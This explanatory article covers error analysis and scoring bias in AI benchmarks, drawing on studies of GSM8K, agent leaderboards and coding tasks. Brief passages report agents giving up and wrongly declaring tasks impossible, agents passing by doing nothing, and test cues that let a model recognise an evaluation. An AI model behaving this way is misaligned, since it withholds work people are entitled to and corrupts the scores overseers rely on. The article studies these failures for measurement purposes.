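# Error analysis of AI benchmark results for scoring bias

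## What a benchmark score measures and how scoring can go wrong

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of tasks the model got right. That number depends on the model, but also on the wording of the questions, the answer key, the software the model runs in, and the program or person that marks the answers. Error analysis means examining the individual outputs to work out why each one passed or failed.

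*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published by the US standards agency NIST in January 2026, describes automated benchmarks as "a common measurement instrument" and says that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

### One item from question to mark

GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, is simple enough to show all the parts of a benchmark. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with about 8,500 word problems, roughly 1,000 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps to solve. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model has to work out her daily earnings. Nine eggs remain, so the answer is $18.

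An item consists of the question, its instructions and everything needed to grade the response. Here the reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct, is 18. In Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, a public implementation of the benchmark, the model is prompted to reason step by step and put its result on a last line beginning "ANSWER:". A scorer then compares that result with the reference answer and gives a mark for an exact match. A scorer is whatever turns an output into a mark, and in other benchmarks it may be a suite of software tests, a human grader or a second language model. The metric is the rule that combines the marks into a score, in this case accuracy, the share of items marked correct.

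Cobbe and colleagues introduced GSM8K to probe the "informal reasoning ability" of language models. Such an ability is a construct, meaning something a benchmark is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) asks evaluators to decide first whether a claim concerns a construct or a criterion. The claim that a model solves 90% of GSM8K-style word problems concerns a criterion, and it mainly requires accurate marking. The claim that the model can reason concerns a construct, so it also requires that reasoning determine which problems the model gets right or wrong.

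### Where a recorded failure can arise

A model may score zero on the Janet's ducks problem because it got the arithmetic wrong. Cobbe and colleagues found that their models often made arithmetic mistakes, especially the smaller ones, and gave them a calculator to reduce these errors. The question itself may also be flawed. If it left out the price per egg, for example, no answer would be correct. Or the answer key may contain a typo, so that the scorer rejects the correct answer, 18. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contained errors serious enough to break them.

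Failures also come from the environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. OpenAI reports in its notes to the GSM8K code that bugs in an early version of the calculator made it fail in roughly 1% of model samples. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) raised their evaluation software's default response limit from 256 tokens (word fragments) to 1,000 because the lower limit cut some models off in the middle of their reasoning.

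The scorer comes last. Zhang and colleagues used one that took the last number in the response and compared it, character by character, with the reference answer. It marked "24.0" wrong where the reference was 24. It also marked responses wrong when another number followed the right answer. For example, "She makes $18 a day by selling 9 eggs" would fail where the answer is 18, because the last number is 9.

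The results file shows the same zero for all of these cases, so distinguishing them requires reading the output alongside the item and the scorer's code.

### False rejections and false acceptances

A false rejection is a correct output that the scorer marks wrong, and a false acceptance is a wrong or incomplete output that the scorer marks right. Cobbe and colleagues noted false acceptances in their own data, where some solutions reached the correct number through flawed reasoning and were still marked right. Marking these solutions right is an error only if the benchmark is meant to measure reasoning rather than just correct results.

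Making a scorer more lenient usually means it rejects fewer correct answers but accepts more wrong ones. In an experiment with open-ended questions, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, mostly because of paraphrases, incomplete lists and partly wrong reference answers, and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which only required either the answer or the reference to contain the other, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones. The true success rate on these 141 answers was 82%, but exact match gave 48% and the looser rule 70%.

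*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) points out that false acceptances inflate the scores of deficient systems and can reinforce bad outputs when the verdicts are used as training rewards. False rejections deflate scores and may slow learning, but they don't reward bad outputs.

Some scoring error is random. A model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output, may pass an answer on one run and fail the identical answer on the next. Averaging over many runs reduces this random error but not the errors the judge makes consistently. Scoring bias is consistent error, in which the scorer regularly favours or penalises certain outputs or models. The 24.0 mistake is an example because it recurs on every run and affects only models that write whole numbers with a decimal point.

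### From true success rate to recorded score

Let p be the share of items a model truly gets right, b the scorer's false rejection rate among correct outputs, and a its false acceptance rate among wrong ones. The recorded success rate q is then the correct outputs that survive marking plus the wrong outputs that slip through:

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

With p = 0.80, b = 0.10 and a = 0.05, correct answers marked correct contribute 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 to the score, and wrong answers marked correct contribute 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. The recorded score is 0.73, seven percentage points below the true score of 0.80, even though the scorer grades 91% of answers accurately.

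*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for model judges and shows that the direction of the error depends on how good the evaluated model is. A weak model produces many wrong outputs, so false acceptances outnumber false rejections and the score comes out too high, whereas a strong model produces more correct outputs that can be falsely rejected, which can make its score too low. The two errors cancel when p = a/(a + b), which is one third for the scorer in the example. The paper also considers a more lenient judge with a = 0.30 and b = 0.10, for which the errors cancel at p = 0.75, so its scores are too high for every model below that level and too low for every model above it.

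If a and b are the same for two models, the recorded gap between them equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − a − b). The scorer above would record a ten-point gap as 8.5 points. The models stay in the same order, apart from chance, as long as a + b is below 1. An analyst who has measured both rates can also solve the formula for p.

### When the scorer produces the ranking

Scoring errors can put models in the wrong order when the error rates differ between models. Suppose two models both truly solve 80% of the items, and the scorer accepts 5% of wrong answers from either. The first model writes its answers in the expected form, and the scorer rejects 2% of its correct answers. The second is wordier, and the scorer rejects 10% of its correct answers. Their recorded scores are 0.794 and 0.73, a gap of 6.4 points even though they solve the same share of items. A third model that truly solves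 only 76% of the items, but has the same scoring error rates as the first, scores 0.757 and also ranks above the wordier model.

Ordinary error bars do not account for scoring bias. On 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference between scores of 0.794 and 0.73 is about 1.9 percentage points, so the gap would be statistically significant even if scoring bias caused it. Adding items narrows the error bars but does not remove the bias.

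Zhang and colleagues had people extract the final answers of eleven models by hand, then compared the resulting scores with the automatic scorer's. Four of the models show the pattern on GSM8K. The last column is the false rejection rate calculated from the two scores, assuming the automatic scorer accepted no wrong answers.

| Model | Answers extracted by hand | Automatic scorer | Implied false rejection rate |
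|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.955 | 0.802 | 16% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 0.952 | 0.898 | 6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.926 | 0.719 | 22% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.805 | 0.792 | 2% |

Claude 3 Sonnet beats Gemini 1.0 Pro by 12 points when the answers are scored by hand, but loses by 7 under the automatic scorer. Claude 3 Opus falls from second place among the eleven models to eighth. These models are from 2024 and the scorer was crude, but more sophisticated scorers have also produced reversals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 points, but one model judge put it 12.7 points behind and another put it 11.5 behind. For the first judge, 1 − a − b was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell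 Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

Benchmarks for agents, models that act through tools over many steps, may record a failure without running the scorer. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined a public leaderboard for an airline customer-service benchmark, which listed nine models under two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. One scaffold was written for the benchmark and the other for general use. On tasks that touch the airline's database, the general scaffold trailed by 13 points. The benchmark grades a conversation only after it formally ends, and the general scaffold often sent a closing message and quit without triggering that ending. The software graded 98% of the specialised scaffold's conversations but only 51% of the general one's, and stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded conversations under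 the benchmark's own rule, the general scaffold's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the two scaffolds tied overall. The general scaffold still trailed for seven of the nine individual models, mostly by a few points, but there is too little data to settle those comparisons.

### Confounders, artefacts, shortcuts and contamination

A scorer can apply its rule faultlessly and the score can still mislead, because something other than the construct decided who passed.

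A confounder is anything that changes the score other than the construct being measured. In arithmetic, the most common example is compliance with an answer format. In the GSM8K scoring code that Oumi distributes, the strict setting looks for a number after four hash signs, and a programmer commented beside it that "this also tests the formatting of the model". XTuner offers the same strict setting alongside a flexible one that takes the last number it finds. Scale AI had people pick out the final answers for its public *Math* leaderboard, so that the ranking would reflect mathematical ability without also testing format compliance. Claude 3 Opus gained substantially, which Scale AI attributed to the "chattiness" of its answers.

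An annotation artefact is a pattern, introduced by how people created the items or labels, that lets a model predict the label without doing the intended task. If the writers of a multiple-choice test tend to make the correct option the longest, a model can score well by picking long options. GSM8K has a milder artefact. Almost all its answers are positive integers, so a model could improve its score by trying again whenever it gets an answer such as 7.5.

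A shortcut is a way to score on a task without having the ability it is meant to test. In the airline benchmark that Liu audited, some tasks only require looking something up, and the scorer passes them if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing passes. Most of the accuracy that the general scaffold regained came from these tasks. On tasks that require a change to the database, where doing nothing fails, the scaffold's accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33.

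Contamination is the presence of benchmark items or their solutions in a model's training data. To test for it, Zhang and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Accuracy on the new set was up to 8% lower for some models, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The faulty answer extraction had little effect on this comparison because it lowered a model's score on both sets by similar amounts. Claude 3 Opus, for example, lost 15 points on the old problems and 13 on the new. The same fault can still distort a comparison between models if it lowers some models' scores more than others.

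### How benchmark authors handle the problem

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model cut them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers, kept 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

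Exact match scoring appeared in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only method in 40.7%, while 17.1% made any use of a model judge. Much of the literature therefore relies on the kind of scorer that penalised Claude 3 Sonnet. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most did not even check for random noise. These percentages depend partly on judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

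Among the review's eight recommendations is that authors conduct an error analysis, with a checklist of three points:

- analyse common failure modes, both qualitatively and quantitatively;
- investigate whether failures go along with confounders rather than with the intended construct;
- if they do, identify and discuss any scoring biases that this reveals.

A fuller version of the checklist adds a fourth point, which is to run experiments or propose directions for raising models' scores.

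The checklist is based on construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the construct. Failures show what a model would have to improve to score higher. If models lose marks on a reasoning benchmark because they reason badly, fixing the failures requires better reasoning, and the benchmark works as intended. But if they lose marks because they write "24.0", a developer can move a model up the ranking by changing its number format, which means the score partly measures formatting. Bean and colleagues therefore treat failures unrelated to the construct as evidence against a benchmark's validity and as a possible reason to revise it.

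Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K and note that Cobbe and colleagues published it without an error analysis, though later researchers sorted models' errors on it into types and used the results to improve models. Cobbe and colleagues did recognize that arithmetic mistakes could confound a measure of reasoning, so they supplied a calculator. But the calculator was part of their experiments, not the benchmark, so groups with different set-ups could get different scores for equally good reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression, which the scorer would then evaluate.

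An analyst who reads only a model's failures will miss shortcuts and false acceptances, because both produce passes. Bean and colleagues give an example of an uninformative pass from AIME, a competition exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so success on it does not predict success with larger numbers.

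## Choosing which failures and passes to examine

A benchmark run can produce thousands of outputs, and an analyst usually has time to read only some of them. How the analyst picks them determines whether the findings apply to the whole benchmark or only to the outputs read. The records from the run also limit what the analyst can find, because many causes of failure don't show in the final answer.

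### What to save before starting

The evaluator should save six things for every attempt.

| Record | What an analyst cannot diagnose without it |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt, including system instructions and tool descriptions | Whether the model received the whole question, and whether its instructions conflicted |
| Full output or, for an agent, the log of every action and tool response | Whether the model made a mistake, refused, gave up, met a broken tool or took a shortcut |
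| Extracted answer | Whether the model answered wrongly or the parser picked out the wrong text |
| Reference answer used in that run | Whether the answer key was wrong at the time |
| Scorer log, with the scorer's input, rules, verdict and error messages | Which rule or test rejected the output, and whether the scorer crashed before reaching a verdict |
| Software versions and settings, such as token and time limits | Whether a limit cut the model off, or a changed library broke the item |

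The exact prompt can be hard to recover afterwards. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each supply part of it. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the example in its guidelines of a bug that cuts off the task instructions before the model sees them, and the model would then look incompetent to anyone who had only its answers.

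Action logs show how an agent failed. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, with about 30% of their messages declaring the task impossible on the information provided. Logs can also reveal confounders. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which could reveal to a model that it was in a test.

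### Items a model always fails and items it sometimes fails

A single run cannot distinguish items a model never solves from items it solves occasionally. If a model solves an item 20% of the time, it fails a single run with probability 0.8, all of five runs with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33, and all of ten with probability 0.11. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks in unfamiliar codebases, seven models attempted each task five times. Of 699 model-task pairs, only 26 earned full credit on every run and 14 earned nothing on every run. The rest earned partial credit or varied from run to run.

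Items that a model fails every time are likely to be a mix of tasks beyond its ability and tasks that no model could pass as written. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that if a frontier model fails all of, say, 100 attempts, the task is usually broken.

Mixed results on an item usually mean that the model can solve it, but unreliably. Bean and colleagues cite an error analysis in which the highest scores came from outputs that the model rarely produced, which showed that it could do the tasks but was unlikely to. Mixed results can also come from ambiguous instructions, occasional crashes and lucky guesses. METR would treat scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated runs of a ten-point task as a warning sign.

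Defects occur both in tasks a model never solves and in tasks it sometimes solves. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a cleaned set of 1,087 coding tasks, of which the model never solved 138, sometimes solved 570 and always solved 379. During the cleaning, language models flagged test checks that seemed to require something the task description left open. Two people reviewed 45 of these flags. Both reviewers upheld all 8 flags from tasks the model never solved and 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes solved.

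### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a random sample, every item has the same chance of selection, so the share of defective items in the sample is an estimate of their share in the benchmark. Random samples are inefficient for finding rare defects. If 2% of items are defective, a random sample of 50 will contain one defective item on average, and about 36% of samples that size will contain none.

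A stratified sample divides the items into groups, such as passes and failures, and draws at random from each. The analyst can then read more items from small but important groups. Dubois and colleagues give the example of a chatbot study in which mental health crises make up only 5% of conversations. A stratified sample also supports a claim about the whole benchmark, as long as the analyst weights each group's result by the group's size.

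A targeted sample consists of outputs that look suspicious. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that hit a token limit, runs that passed in surprisingly few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Statistical flags, which the section on defective questions covers, can also identify suspicious items. OpenAI chose 138 coding tasks for an audit because a model often failed them. Targeting can prove that a defect exists and usually finds more defects per hour of reading, but the defect rate among suspicious items is a poor guide to the rate among the others.

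Kirgis and colleagues studied τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer. They first looked for tasks with success rates below 5% across 13 agents, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed more often, and used these to write criteria for recognising a flawed task. Two model judges then applied the criteria to the whole benchmark, and the researchers checked the tasks by hand. They found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. Because the search was not limited to the tasks that first looked suspicious, this figure describes the benchmark as a whole.

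When a benchmark is too large to check in full, an analyst can examine the flagged items and a random sample of the unflagged ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports that, of 79 randomly chosen tasks that its screening had cleared, two had tests that could still reject a correct solution.

### Why examining only failures can only raise a score

Reviewing only failures can raise a benchmark score but cannot lower it, because incorrect passes go unexamined. The audit in *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole programs from scratch, could only change failures into passes. A model judge examined the failures in 744 attempts and attributed at least one failure to the task in 29 of them. Ignoring those failures would turn 16 attempts into passes. The other 13 would still fail because the model had also made mistakes.

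Suppose a model passes 700 of 1,000 items, for a recorded score of 70%. An analyst reviews all 300 failures and finds 60 false rejections, which would raise the score to 76%. The analyst then reviews a random sample of 100 passes and finds 10 false acceptances. At that rate, about 70 of the 700 passes are false acceptances, so the corrected score is about 69% (700 + 60 − 70 = 690 correct answers).

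| | Actually correct | Actually wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as passes | 630 (estimated) | 70 (estimated) | 700 |
| Recorded as failures | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

In this stratified sample, the analyst read all the failures but only a seventh of the passes, so each false acceptance in the sample stands for seven in the benchmark. Subtracting 10 instead of 70 would give a score of 75% instead of 69%. The 69% is uncertain because the analyst read only 100 passes, and the section on correcting scores gives the size of that uncertainty.

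In the example, the share of passes that are wrong also differs from the scorer's false acceptance rate. One in ten passes is wrong, but the scorer accepted 70 of 310 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 23%. It also rejected 60 of 690 correct answers, a false rejection rate of 9%. The two kinds of error would cancel if 60 of the 700 passes, or 8.6%, were wrong.

Medical researchers have made the same mistake when comparing a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one. In discrepant resolution, they recheck only the patients on whom the two tests disagree and assume that the tests are right wherever they agree. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives an example with 220 patients. The tests agree on 211 of them, but both are wrong about seven of those. The guidance recommends rechecking at least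 some of the agreements too. A benchmark pass is also an agreement, between the model's answer and the reference answer, and both may be wrong.

Checking passes turns up more errors on some benchmarks than on others. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a check of all 216 passing bug fixes that differed from the reference solution, which found four wrong (1.85%). It compares this with 6.5% in a sample of 101 from LiveCodeBench, where models write code from scratch. A bug fix starts from a nearly correct program, which may leave less room for errors that the tests miss.

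Kirgis and colleagues' criterion-by-criterion procedure for model judges skips any run marked as a pass. Excluding the 25 flawed airline tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, but some of the remaining passes may still be undeserved. In the airline benchmark that Liu audited, an agent could pass some tasks by doing nothing, which a review of failures would never reveal.

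Evaluators sometimes deliberately correct only failures. METR's 2024 guidelines allow them to count a run as a success if it failed for an easily fixable reason, such as a formatting error or a refusal. The aim is to estimate the most a model could do with moderate further work, because underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it. Scores corrected this way are unsuitable for ranking models by how they perform without that work.

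### Reviewers and what they should see

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an answer. Reviewers often disagree, however. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 of the 50 airline tasks as flawed, and Amazon researchers, who also audited them, flagged 24. But the two teams agreed on only 41 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues alone flagged five, and Amazon alone flagged four. For matters of judgement, Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend using several reviewers who don't know what an automated check concluded or what result the researcher expects.

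Blinding a benchmark audit means hiding the model's name and the recorded mark from reviewers. A reviewer who knows that an answer failed may look for an error in it, and one who knows which model wrote it may judge it more leniently. Mixing passes with failures in random order keeps reviewers from guessing the mark. Including unflagged items as controls also measures how readily reviewers find fault. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, two reviewers saw 30 test checks that the models had not flagged. One reviewer objected to three and the other to one.

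For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, without knowing who or what had written them. As a control, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a change is bad. Even after adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the objections concerned style, so not all of these passes are false acceptances.

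In the main review, METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed automated tests, because the maintainers could not run the tests themselves. This may have made them more lenient. METR also had them review 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 bugs, and found valid changes for only one of those bugs.

### When developers audit their own models

A developer that audits only its own model's failures has a conflict of interest. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. One of its researchers then found vague instructions, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a scorer that rejected 96.12 where the reference was 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. The faults were real, but the new score also reflects the new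 scaffold, so it is not comparable with the scores of models that nobody retested under the same conditions.

Applying the repairs to every model removes only part of the bias, because the developer never looked for faults that lowered other models' scores. For example, four models in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) each solved 43 of 61 tasks and failed 18, but any two of them had different results on 6 to 14 tasks. An audit of one model's failures would miss three to seven of the tasks that another model failed, as well as every undeserved pass.

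A fairer audit samples the same items for all models, includes passes as well as failures, and rescores every model after each repair. METR's guidelines suggest that an outside reviewer can check the work by reading the transcripts and the stated reason for each failure. Using a model judge does not make an audit independent. In *E2E-SWE*, Claude Opus 5 assessed the failures of four models, including its own.

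### The 114 coding tasks that six models failed

Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, chose to examine the coding tasks that every model they tested had failed. They gave 865 tasks from four benchmarks to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen3-Coder. Each model wrote one solution per task, which counted as correct only if it passed every test. All six failed 114 tasks, of which 76 came from BigCodeBench-Hard, 35 from LiveCodeBench, two from MBPP and one from HumanEval. The researchers read the six solutions to each of these tasks alongside the tests they had failed, and found four patterns.

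| Pattern | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 67 | A sales forecast that cannot handle a trend that changes direction |
| Wrong type of problem | 45 | A question about nested brackets treated as the familiar problem of balanced brackets |
| Formatting mistake | 42 | Digits returned without the required quotation marks |
| Mishandled edge case | 29 | A file converter that ignores subfolders |

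The counts add up to 183 because a task could show more than one pattern. Many failures on BigCodeBench-Hard also came from vague prompts combined with strict tests, such as when a model had to guess a file's column names. The study doesn't count these cases, so it is unclear how many of the 114 tasks show a weakness in the models.

The selection also does not show that the tasks were beyond the models, since each model had only one attempt at each task. If six models each had an independent 20% chance of solving a task, all six would still fail it 26% of the time. The researchers also left out Gemini and Grok because of their cost, and either might have solved some of the tasks.

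The patterns may not be typical of failures in general. The 114 shared tasks account for 684 of the six models' 1,344 failures, about half. Of Llama's 265 failures, 151 were on other tasks. The sample also contains no passes, so researchers cannot use it to find false acceptances or to check whether the same patterns appear in solutions that passed. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing how often a pattern occurs in passes and in failures before linking it to the outcome. Sharifloo and colleagues made this comparison for code complexity, using all 865 tasks, and found a clear link with failure only on LiveCodeBench.

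To learn why Llama had the best score on BigCodeBench-Hard, the researchers examined tasks that it passed and other models failed, since tasks that every model fails cannot explain a difference in scores. One prompt called for a loop over all the addresses in a network. Llama included every address and passed, while Claude Sonnet 4 failed because it skipped two reserved addresses, as is normal networking practice.

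## Sorting failures into categories and testing the categories

After reading a sample of outputs, an analyst counts how many failed for each reason. This requires an error taxonomy, a set of defined categories of failure. The counts depend heavily on how people or models write and apply the categories, so the categories need testing too.

### Building categories by hand

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, describe a manual procedure that comes from qualitative research. A reader who knows the subject writes a free-form note on what went wrong in each output, then groups similar notes into categories and counts the failures in each. The reader continues until new outputs stop revealing new kinds of failure or changing the existing categories. Husain and Shankar advise annotating at least 30 outputs before looking at a model's suggestions, and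 suggest a working pool of about 100 varied outputs.

The analyst writes notes before choosing categories because a ready-made list can miss failures the analyst did not expect. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes writing a rubric before looking at any data as a common mistake. For example, a list of reasoning, knowledge and arithmetic errors has no category for a correct answer that the scorer rejected.

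Each category then needs a written rule for what belongs in it, with examples. For arithmetic errors on the Janet's ducks problem, where nine eggs sell at $2 each, the rule might be:

- Include cases where the model sets up the right calculation but gets a number wrong, such as 9 × 2 = 16.
- Exclude cases where the model calculates correctly from a wrong set-up, such as forgetting the muffins and selling 13 eggs.
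- Treat a number copied wrongly from the question as a reading error.

The third rule could have been the opposite, but without it two readers would probably sort such cases differently. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) sorted 705 problems reported by users of open-source models, using a guide with definitions and borderline examples for 60 categories. Thirty-three categories described symptoms, such as poor-quality text, and 27 described root causes, such as a memory allocation error. Because the lists were separate, annotators never had to choose between labelling a symptom and labelling its cause. Two annotators labelled each report independently, and the team then settled their disagreements. The annotators' agreement exceeded 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, which is explained below.

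Category definitions usually change as the analyst sees more cases, so the analyst has to relabel every case under the final definitions before counting. Husain describes a tool that helps by checking earlier records whenever the analyst adds a new pattern. The tool also uses the labels so far to choose which outputs to show next. This helps find rare failures but produces a targeted sample, so the analyst should apply the finished categories to a random sample before counting.

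### Why the first division should be by cause

An analyst should first determine whether a failure came from the model, the item, the environment or the scorer. Only model failures are evidence about the model's ability. The other kinds need different fixes, such as correcting the answer key, installing a missing library or changing the marking rule.

*MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, lists the model's own errors alongside errors in the benchmark and its scoring. Expert annotators reviewed 120 randomly chosen errors by GPT-4o and attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation. Smaller categories included annotation errors (2%) and answer extraction errors (1%), neither of which is the model's fault. GPT-4o failed 27.4% of the items, so if the sample is typical, these two causes lowered its score by about 0.8 percentage points,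 though this estimate rests on only three or four cases. In another 5% of errors the model selected no option, which could be its own failure or the result of a token limit.

*RoadmapBench* (2026), a benchmark of long software upgrades, first separates failures caused by the task from those caused by the model. Experts classify each failure by reading the agent's log and the test results. Task defects include missing instructions, overly strict tests, missing software and errors in the grading program. Model failures include a design that does not match the specification, a bug in a sound design, and an error that the agent noticed but could not fix in time.

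Reading a failed result may not be enough to identify the cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the scorer and the environment before blaming the agent. Its controlled test for this is to rerun the same code with one thing changed, such as the environment, and see whether it still fails. If the code passes in a clean environment, the original environment probably caused the failure.

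Some failures are caused by both the benchmark and the agent, for instance when a tool breaks and the agent then responds badly. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instructs its model judge that if the tool, grader or environment really was faulty, it must not shift the blame to the agent merely because the agent recovered clumsily. The person responsible for the benchmark still has to decide what to do with the item. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* requires a named human to approve any finding that would remove an item or alter a reported result.

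### Several labels per case

A single output can go wrong in more than one way. Sharifloo and colleagues found 183 patterns in 114 failed tasks. If each failure gets only one label, the count depends on which problem the labeller prefers.

One solution is to record a main label and any others that apply. Reviewers for *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* did this for 263 failures. The main label marked the earliest mistake that explained the outcome, and secondary labels marked separate problems, such as carrying a known failure forward or continuing to patch code that was already broken. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult stronger models, also recorded every category present in a failed run. On coding tasks, agents often failed to check their work, and some consultation setups also led them to ignore the advice.

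Many analysts record only the first error, because an early mistake often causes later ones and counting them all would overstate the number of separate problems. Husain and Shankar recommend starting this way but also allow tagging every independent failure if time permits.

Recording only the first error hides later errors that the first one did not cause. Suppose a model fails 80 items. In 30 it only misreads the question, in 20 it only makes an arithmetic mistake, and in 30 it misreads the question and then also makes an unrelated arithmetic mistake. A count of first errors gives 60 misreadings and 20 arithmetic mistakes, although the model made arithmetic mistakes in 50 items. A developer who used this count and fixed every misreading would expect 60 more passes but get only 30, because the other 30 items would still fail on arithmetic.

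The first error is not always the one that produced the wrong answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a physics solution in which the model misstates the height of a drop as 2R instead of R at step 2, then makes a separate mistake at step 7 that determines the final number. Its annotators labelled step 2 because their rule was to mark the earliest false statement, even if the model later repaired it. *InT* (2026) uses a stricter rule and looks for the first critical error, one that disrupts the reasoning and that the model never corrects. That rule would probably still select step 2 here. An analyst who wants to know what produced the answer has to record both steps.

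### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If two people apply the same definitions to the same failures and choose different categories, the counts say more about the labellers than about the model. Simple percentage agreement is a poor test of this, because two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

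Suppose two raters decide whether each failure is a reasoning error. They agree on 80% of cases, and each says yes 70% of the time. By chance, both would say yes in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both would say no in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52.

Agreement of 80% can be worthless for a rare category. If two raters each say yes in 10% of cases but never in the same ones, they still agree on the 80% where both say no. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is −0.11. Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all cases belong to one category, so an analyst should publish the full table of the two raters' answers alongside kappa.

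A single agreement score for a whole taxonomy can hide categories that labellers apply inconsistently. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined models compressed to use less memory. Two people applied its categories with a kappa of 0.906. A model judge then labelled 30,000 outputs, and a second model judge checked 600 of them. The two judges agreed on 71.3% overall and on about 90% of the outputs with no failure, but on only 7.7% of cases of unnecessary computation and on none of the cases where a small early error grew unnoticed. The paper therefore treats its results for those two categories as less certain.

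That example also shows why agreement between people does not validate a model that applies the same categories. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports agreement between a person and a model separately from agreement between two people. A person and a language model labelled the whole dataset, with a kappa of 0.72 for failures from the research literature and 0.81 for failures from the code-sharing site GitHub. A second person then labelled a sample without seeing the earlier labels, to check agreement between people. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), two people gave the same one of six labels to 71% of 300 failures before settling their differences. The automatic rules matched the settled labels on only 154 of the 300 (51%), a kappa of 0.355.

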